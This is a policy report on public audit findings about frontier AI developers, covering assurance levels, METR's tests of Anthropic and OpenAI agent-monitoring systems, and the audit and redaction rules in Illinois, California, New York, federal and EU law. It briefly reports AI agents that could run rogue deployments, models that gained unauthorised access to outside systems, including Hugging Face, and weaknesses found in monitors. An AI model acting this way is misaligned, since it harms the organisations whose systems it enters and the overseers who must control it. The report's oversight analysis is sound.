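# What happens to AI developers when safety audit findings are made public: reputation, regulators and lawsuits

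## What is a safety audit finding, and how does it become public?

A safety audit of an AI company is an independent check, using non-public information, of whether the company's safety claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. This report concerns companies that build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of them publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. For the first few years, outsiders could read these frameworks but had little way to find out whether the companies followed them. In 2026 a few outside evaluators began working inside the companies, and some of their findings are now public. How a finding affects the company depends partly on what kind of statement it is and who made it.

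### Findings, disclosures and allegations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an audit should be. In its definition, an audit combines verification and evaluation, and also requires a standard to judge against and deep access to non-public information. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company reports using to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Testing whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack is therefore an evaluation. An audit would check whether the company ran the tests it promised on the model it released, and then acted on the results as its framework requires.

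Most published outside work on frontier models is still evaluation rather than auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop these models, lists three jobs for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods on the same question, and providing expertise the developer lacks. Its report does not cover auditing or regulatory compliance. Even outside evaluation is limited. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally and funded some of the outside evaluators.

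A non-compliance finding is an auditor's or evaluator's conclusion that a developer departed from a law, a standard or its own published commitments. Many alarming findings don't meet that definition. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with the companies' cooperation. Its *Progress Report* (2026) said that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. A company can carry such a risk while keeping every promise in its framework, in which case a regulator or claimant has weaker grounds for action than the headline suggests.

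News reports often present two other kinds of statement as audit findings. One is the developer's own disclosure of an incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a disclosure by Anthropic, which reported that its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The basic facts in such a disclosure are usually reliable, since a company has no reason to invent an embarrassing incident. But the company chooses what to include, when to release it and how to describe the cause, and it seldom says whether it broke a rule.

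The other is a watchdog's allegation, in which an advocacy group, journalist or academic uses public information to claim that a developer has broken a law or a promise. The critic may be right but lacks the internal records that would settle the matter, so the company can answer that the critic has misunderstood. Critics can also be right about something that is not a breach. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that, according to an outside review, leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A company that weakens a commitment by rewriting its framework, and then follows the new text, has not violated that commitment.

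An audit finding should carry more weight than other kinds of evidence because the auditor has seen the internal records and, in principle, has no stake in the answer. How much more depends on what the auditor looked at and for how long.

### What an audit covers, and how sure it can be

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and harms that emerge from wide social use, such as addiction or helping users harm themselves. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, meaning its models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, including who approves a release and what incentives that person faces.

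They insist that an audit cover the whole company because an auditor can be correct about one component and still give readers a false picture. A developer runs many models at once, and the flagship product may be the safest of them. A company might also connect a new tool or relax a filter after testing, and the authors estimate that a conclusion that was accurate when written can mislead within days or weeks. Good security on the public product doesn't prove that the company stores its models securely. Each of these gaps matters when a customer or a court asks whether a finding about one system in March applies to another system in September.

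To show how much confidence a given audit deserves, the same authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Readiness as of January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an external interface; a limited set of internal documents; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
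| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internals; safety documents; records of decisions and past incidents; staff across several departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, with authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Systems, hardware and governance in full, so as to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

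The paper recommends that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones reach AAL-2 soon. At these two levels, auditors can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive them. A clean report at AAL-1 therefore doesn't rule out problems that the company hid. An adverse finding at the same level is more reliable because companies do not fake weaknesses, although an auditor with limited access can still misread what they see.

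*Frontier AI Auditing* both describes audits and argues for them, and several of its authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research. No regulator has to use the levels it proposes.

### An example: METR at Anthropic

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. The system is meant to flag harmful behaviour for review. Charnock and colleagues count this test as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

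The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is a fair argument for giving evaluators internal access.

The exercise involved one person examining part of one safeguard for about as long as the shortest AAL-1 audit, though with closer access than that level requires. It found weaknesses but did not establish non-compliance. Charnock and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that comes closer to non-compliance, in which an evaluator discovers that a monitoring system missed unauthorised activity by agents after the developer had publicly vouched for the system's effectiveness. The technical fault could be the same in both cases, but in the hypothetical one a regulator or claimant could hold the company to its public assurance.

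METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), METR uncovered several new vulnerabilities in October. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR said it had not evaluated that claim. A reported fix should be treated as the developer's claim until someone checks it.

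### From the auditor's draft to the public

The auditor usually shows a draft of its findings to the developer before anyone else reads them. The developer can then correct factual errors and ask for redactions, which remove text to protect things such as trade secrets or security. The company may also fix the fault in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues expect this, noting that frontier AI audits allow for remediation before publication. Published reports may therefore show fewer unfixed faults than the auditors found.

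How much of an audit's findings becomes public varies widely, and depends on statute for some audits and on private contracts for the rest. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from no information, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under the scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the public might get a summary or a redacted version, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators read the full text.

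Developers have reasons to agree to publication. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines a narrower kind of audit that checks only whether a company follows its own framework. It lists three benefits for the company: staff probably comply more closely when they expect a check, outsiders such as governments and rival developers gain assurance, and the company's own directors and employees gain assurance too. The paper also lists drawbacks, including leaks of sensitive information, cost, employees censoring themselves in front of the reviewer, and reputational damage.

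GovAI is concerned with reputational damage from inaccurate results, a problem that a more competent reviewer can reduce. Charnock and colleagues consider the harder case, in which the finding is accurate but the company would rather keep it private. They argue that developers will largely have to bear that risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would assure no one. They add that a company can improve its reputation by submitting to credible scrutiny and showing how it responds.

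### What companies have done about findings so far

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, provides the best count of such responses. The Belfer Center published it in November 2026. It covers 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to something that may be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

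They then looked for public evidence that the company had acted. A response counted only if it was specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and credited the finding. Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such response. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

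A finding falls within the 86% even if the developer fixed the fault quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning who had found the fault. Companies have an obvious motive to do this, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of findings they ignored than an estimate of it. It is better evidence that silence did not regularly lose developers customers or draw in regulators, since more of them would probably have responded publicly if it had. Most of these reports, however, came from evaluators testing models, and companies might find it harder to ignore an auditor's formal conclusion that they broke the law.

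### Four routes from finding to consequence

A published finding costs a developer nothing until someone acts on it. There are four main routes by which that can happen.

The first is lost business, when customers or business partners cancel, delay or never sign contracts. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers that pass rigorous audits will have an advantage in procurement, particularly with governments and regulated industries. If so, a developer that fails should lose business to its rivals. This argument is a prediction, and it assumes that buyers can switch to another developer.

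Investors may also lose confidence. Shareholders can sell, private backers can demand better terms, and insurers can raise their prices or decline to cover the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits would also help developers get insurance, by giving insurers the risk data they need to write policies for AI developers at all.

Public enforcement is action by a government body, such as a state attorney general, against a company it believes has broken the law. The case may end in a fine, a settlement or an order to change a practice, and the people harmed may not receive any of the money.

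The last route is a private suit, most often a tort suit, which is a civil claim for compensation by someone who says that another's wrongful conduct or defective product harmed them. The claimant generally has to prove both the fault and that it caused the harm, so a finding about a company's practices rarely wins a case by itself. Much then depends on discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can force the other, and third parties, to hand over relevant documents. The claimant may obtain material this way that neither the auditor nor the company published.

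An audit can help either side in court. A claimant may use it to argue that the company knew of a weakness and did not fix it. Brundage and colleagues stress that a company that deployed an audited system can point to the audit as proof of reasonable care. One route can also lead to another, since an enforcement action gives investors new information and documents from a lawsuit can prompt a regulator to investigate.

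### The evidence available before 2028

No audit report required by a US state frontier AI law exists yet. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits starting in 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that California and Virginia are still working out standards, registration or licensing for auditors.

Voluntary audits may come sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is not binding and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies' deadline for minimum internal standards on technical safety controls is a month later, so an auditor could start work before those standards exist. The contracts companies sign can also provide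 less than they promised. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they provided less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Four kinds of evidence have to substitute for the missing reports. Voluntary assessments such as METR's are the most similar to them, but companies choose whether to host these assessments, and those that do may well have the least to hide. Incident disclosures show how customers, investors and officials react to bad safety news. But it is hard to separate their reaction to the event itself, such as the intrusion by OpenAI's models into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, from their reaction to anything an evaluator wrote about it. Watchdog complaints test whether regulators will act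 on an accusation of non-compliance that no auditor has backed. Evidence on the effect of an actual failed audit has to come from older regimes in other industries, such as financial accounting, where auditors follow settled standards that AI auditors do not yet have.

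## What do the laws require developers to publish, and what may they withhold?

Illinois became the first US state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor and publish the result when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. For now, the evidence on what developers will have to reveal comes from the text of the statutes and one federal bill, where small differences in wording determine who can read a bad finding.

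### What the Illinois auditor checks

The enrolled text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

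The auditor tests compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the audit as covering the Act's requirements in general, which is broader than the Act's text.

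The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the audit covers. The risk must be one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, a crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The audit would normally not cover a company's handling of distressed teenagers who confide in its chatbot, even though that might matter a lot in a lawsuit.

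The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the framework is any good. The developer has to describe how it approaches ten topics, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased models and internal governance, but the Act sets no minimum standard for most of them. This gives companies a reason to promise little and write vaguely, because they then have fewer commitments to breach. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the example of a developer writing that it "may" seek outside expert input, a commitment that no auditor can meaningfully test. A company that weakens an existing framework must still publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change.

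The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality terms.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. The report must describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. To help readers judge the audit itself, it must state who took part, what conflicts of interest they had, what method they used and what kind of information they saw. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

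Auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has not agreed on any for AI safety. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill partly for this reason, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The NYU Stern Center replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to prepare and that the law will create a supply of auditors. The point about supply seems plausible, but the first auditors will probably use different methods, which would make it hard to compare a bad report on one developer with a clean report on another.

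### What the public sees

The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to post on its website a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". The developer writes the summary and makes the redactions. The Act does not specify what the summary must contain, though the ban on misleading statements about compliance with the framework should stop a company from describing a bad report as a good one. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so a company and its auditor could discuss a draft for months before the 30 days begin.

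A developer may redact text only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It may not redact text just to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. The list also omits "confidential business information", although that phrase appears in the clause that lets developers impose security rules on auditors. A court could treat the omission as deliberate, in which case developers would have to leave in commercially sensitive facts that are not trade secrets.

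For each redaction, the developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the redacted text for five years, and the full audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Under the law, the developer sends a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. If either office asks for access to the report, it gets access "with redactions". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes the state's copy as redacted. Some summaries of the law wrongly say that the state receives the unredacted report. They may be misreading a later clause, which exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of the report that the state holds. That clause allows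 for officials obtaining a full copy, perhaps during an investigation, but gives them no right to one.

This leaves a weak check on over-redaction. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a report with half its findings redacted for no good reason arguably isn't compliant. But officials would have to start that case without having seen the redacted text. The next year's auditor is better placed to catch over-redaction, because the auditor can read both versions and the audit covers compliance with section 10, which includes the redaction rules.

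Journalists and claimants can't fill the gap by asking the state for its files. The Illinois General Assembly exempted five kinds of record from the Freedom of Information Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents
- assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models
- unredacted audit reports
- auditors' work papers and notes
- reports from employees who raise safety concerns

These exemptions apply to records the state holds. They do not determine whether a claimant can force the developer or the auditor to hand over the same documents in a lawsuit.

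### Substantial compliance and the penalty clause

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to have the audit done, fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report a safety incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it. The Act does not give individuals a new right to sue over violations, but it does not affect their existing remedies.

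A developer can pass its audit and still be sued, because the auditor assesses whether it "substantially" complied, and the penalty clause does not include that word. Suppose a company keeps 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework. An auditor could reasonably report substantial compliance and list the fortieth as a material deviation. The company could then truthfully announce that it had passed, and the attorney general could still sue over the broken commitment.

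A company can also commit a minor breach of its framework that is punishable but never appears in the report, because the auditor only has to describe material deviations. An attorney general is unlikely to spend much effort on trivial breaches, and the penalty depends on severity. More importantly, a published "material deviation" from a framework comes very close to describing a violation. The company might dispute the auditor's facts or interpretation, but it can't easily argue that a breach its own auditor called material was too small to count.

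The Act is less clear about how to count violations. If a developer skips the same promised test on three models, the attorney general might allege one violation or three.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer had revenue of just over $500 million in 2027. In its framework, it promises to complete a catastrophic risk assessment before staff use any new model extensively inside the company. On 20 January 2028, research teams start using a new model without one. The auditor notices, and the company receives the final report on 1 March.

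The Illinois duty to have and follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so a first audit report delivered on 1 March could cover only two months in which that duty applied. If the company had skipped the assessment in 2027, it would not have broken the Illinois Act, although it might have broken California's.

By 31 March the company must post its summary and the redacted report, and send the redacted report to the two state offices. The published version should include the auditor's conclusion on whether the company substantially complied, a description of the skipped assessment if the auditor judged it material, the company's reason for skipping it, and the recommended fix. The table shows how the grounds for redaction would probably apply to particular passages.

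| Passage in the auditor's report | Can the developer black it out? |
| --- | --- |
| The company did not carry out the promised assessment | Probably not, since none of the five grounds fits |
| A manager skipped the assessment to save time | Probably not, since this is embarrassing rather than secret |
| The name and purpose of the unreleased model | Arguable, if the company treats its plans as a trade secret |
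| How the company trained the model | Yes, if the method is a trade secret |
| A flaw that would let someone steal the model | Yes, to protect cybersecurity |

The company holds the full report, and the auditor has seen all of it. The public, the agency and the attorney general see the same redacted version, and someone who files a public-records request gets nothing more.

The largest fine for the skipped assessment, as a first violation, would be $1 million, or 0.2% of the company's $500 million annual revenue. If the company also missed the 31 March deadline, and a court treated that as a subsequent violation, the maximum would rise by $3 million to $4 million, or 0.8% of revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion, the same fines would be 0.02% and 0.08% of revenue.

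Fines on this scale are unlikely to change the behaviour of a company that spends billions on computing. If an Illinois audit does serious harm to a developer, most of that harm will have to come from how customers, investors, other regulators and courts respond to the published finding, so the redactions matter more than the fine.

### California and New York dropped their audits

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Illinois copied much of it. Developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports. They may redact them on the same grounds, and must likewise describe and justify what they remove. They do not have to hire an auditor. Legislators responded to opponents by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030 that was in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).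 They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internally used models confidential.

California can still fine a developer that breaks its own framework. Without an auditor, though, the state has to learn of the breach from a whistleblower, an incident report or someone outside the company. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

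The incident reports are also a narrow source. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so an event can make headlines around the world without meeting it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face.

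The fullest guide to putting SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to check the companies' claims. It argues that whether the bargain works will depend on choices California still has to make, including how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort through incident reports. It also calls on the state to strengthen the outside organisations that assess developers. The level of detail matters most for compliance findings, since an auditor in Illinois or an official in California can establish a breach only if the developer's promise is specific enough to check. Some contributors to the paper have since joined organisations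 with a stake in these choices, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives the incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, had a similar history. The state legislature passed a version with an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks. The NYU Stern Center reports that industry heavily influenced those talks. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework rules as largely identical. New York's penalties match those of Illinois, at $1 million and then $3 million. New York's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, such as an order to carry out a missing assessment, while the Illinois penalty section provides only for financial penalties.

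### The federal bill and the status of pre-emption

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further than any state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It would require an annual compliance audit much like the Illinois one, with the same 30-day deadline for a summary and a redacted report. It would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

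The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. This organization would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. It would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version.

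The bill would also require a company that redacts a published audit report to send the unredacted copy to a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce. The US attorney general could also see the full text of licensed assessors' reports. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who opt in, could challenge a redaction in those reports as too broad, and the under secretary would have 30 days to rule.

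In exchange, developers could also redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could read that phrase very widely, because nearly everything in a safety audit concerns how the company prevents risk, including the mechanisms that failed. Unless regulations narrow the phrase, the public might see less under the federal bill than under SB 315, even though the government would see more.

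The penalties are much heavier, up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. If the skipped assessment in the example counted as a continuing violation from 20 January to the end of February 2028, the penalty for those 41 days could reach $41 million, about 8% of the company's revenue.

The bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, with no further action by September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

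The bill's other purpose is to pre-empt state law with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft would do this for three years. The version introduced would bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets and says that generally applicable state laws would survive.

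The state laws remain in force for now. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes the future of these laws harder to predict. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

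Illinois can designate a federal law whose audit and incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer could then comply with the Illinois Act by following the federal law, and failing to meet the federal standard would count as a violation of the Illinois Act.

### The European Union

The EU relies on outside evaluation of models instead of an annual compliance audit. Its AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an existing model, or safer. The evaluators examine the model's risks,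 but the Code doesn't require them to check whether the company kept its promises, so they are less likely than an Illinois auditor to produce a non-compliance finding.

Signatories to the Code have to publish less than developers do under Illinois law. They publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which covers more than trade secrets. But the European AI Office sees more than the Illinois regulator does, because signatories give it unredacted access to their frameworks.

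The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the news site The Next Web reported that month. A company with $5 billion in turnover could be fined up to $150 million.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Audit duty | Publication | Redaction | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
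| Illinois SB 315: signed; audits from 2028 | Annual compliance audit | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Five grounds; state gets the redacted copy | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53: in force | None | Frameworks and transparency reports | Same grounds as Illinois | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: in force from 1 January 2027 | None | Frameworks and transparency reports | Largely the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
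| Federal H.R. 9925: not enacted | Annual compliance audit; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Adds "risk-prevention mechanisms"; Commerce gets the full copy | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: enforceable since August 2026 | None; external evaluation of most new models | Summaries, where necessary to address systemic risk | Safeguards and sensitive commercial information | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

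### How much should the public see?

The case for fuller publication is that self-reporting has limits. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill, California convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. The group wanted policymakers to prioritise public-facing transparency and called for third-party risk assessments, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The group's report used the tobacco industry as a warning that companies can distort public beliefs even when good evidence exists. A heavily redacted audit carries some of the same danger, because the company chooses what to remove and writes the summary that most people will read.

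The small size of the fines strengthens this case. When the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue, the state is relying on others, such as customers and insurers, to react to the finding, and they can't react to a deviation that has been redacted. Publication might also discourage vague frameworks, if auditors are willing to write that a commitment was too vague to test.

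Developers also have reasons for confidentiality. Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist giving auditors access to their models because it could expose trade secrets and private information, and that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to copy a model or defeat its safeguards. Publication increases the risk because anyone can read a public report, and a detailed account of why a company's monitoring failed would help an attacker until the flaw is fixed. Confidentiality may also improve the audit by reducing self-censorship among employees, which GovAI listed as a drawback of outside reviews. An auditor who expects the report to be published might also soften the draft.

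These are good reasons to keep technical detail from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep it from the attorney general, who has to decide whether a redaction was justified and whether the company broke the law. Illinois has already exempted the unredacted report from public records requests, which are the usual worry when regulators hold sensitive documents. The legislature could therefore give the attorney general the full text without making it public.

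## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish when the audit is voluntary?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, what the public learns from an assessment inside a US AI company will depend mostly on the company's contract with the evaluator. Because the developer can refuse access, it can limit what evaluators publish as a condition of letting them in. This section draws on evidence about voluntary assessments, including contract excerpts, announcements by companies and evaluators, and press reports about the negotiations.

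OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts at the time. A tester could publish research only for non-commercial purposes, and only with OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information included the tester's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. A tester who found a serious problem before a model's release therefore needed OpenAI's permission to publish it, and could not freely disclose that requirement. In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would probably be obsolete by then.

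OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and at least one evaluator, METR, found the result acceptable. METR's report on GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that the omissions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. He thought such a review reasonable for a report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". An audit is supposed to provide robust formal oversight, so auditors need stronger rights over what they publish.

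### Four levels of disclosure

In a September 2026 GovAI paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe four options for publication. In all four, the evaluators give the developer their full findings in private.

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public learns | What the developer still risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | A leak, or a lawsuit that uncovers what the company knew |
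| A statement that a review occurred | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | The same, plus a charge of misleading people if it cites the review as reassurance despite bad findings |
| A summary | The main findings and recommendations, the evaluators' access and the limits of their work | Bad publicity and questions from regulators, though critics have little evidence to work with |
| A detailed report | All of that, plus methods, supporting evidence and unresolved questions | The most publicity, and specific evidence that a regulator or claimant can use |

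Keeping audit findings private protects a developer's reputation more than it protects the developer in court. A developer that ignores a private warning may be in a worse legal position than one that never sought an audit, because its own files show that it knew about the problem. A claimant may or may not be able to obtain those files.

Publishing only the fact that a review took place may be worse for the public than publishing nothing. Charnock and colleagues warn that readers could take participation as a sign that the developer's practices are adequate. The developer would then gain credibility even if the review went badly.

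The choice between a summary and a detailed report matters most for findings that are open to interpretation. The paper's example is a near miss, which a developer might want to leave out of a summary because no harm resulted, even though it revealed an important weakness. Detail can also help the developer. METR found a bug at Anthropic that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. A summary that mentioned only "gaps in monitoring" would have made Anthropic look worse.

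### Drafts, replies and exit clauses

The parties also have to agree on what happens between the first draft and publication. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer have a limited time to submit corrections and redaction requests, and that the evaluator keep the right to decide the wording and conclusions.

Fact-checking can improve a report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier drafts, and they spent six days there in total. But without a deadline, a company could keep disputing a draft until people lose interest in the model it describes.

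The developer may also want time to fix a fault before anyone reads about it. OpenAI included this among the seven principles for outside assessors that it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies time for fixes too, and the delay is reasonable as long as the report still describes the original fault.

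Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a reply that lists the recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable, and explains why it rejects any others. The reply lets the company respond to the findings, but it also commits the company to new actions. If the company promises to repair a monitoring system by June and doesn't, the next evaluator can check that specific promise, and a regulator may have grounds to call the original statement misleading.

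An exit clause goes much further than any of these terms because it lets the developer block the findings altogether, although the evaluator can still disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement. The argument for exit clauses is that nervous companies are more likely to take part if they have one. The drawback is that the developer can replace a detailed report with a bare statement when the report's contents matter most.

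Readers could partly correct for this if they knew about the clause. If a developer publishes three favourable reviews and then uses its exit clause on the fourth, readers will suspect that the fourth was bad. They can't infer this if the contract is secret, as OpenAI's 2025 terms were by default. An evaluator that accepts an exit clause should therefore at least insist on the right to disclose the clause in advance.

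### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cited two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

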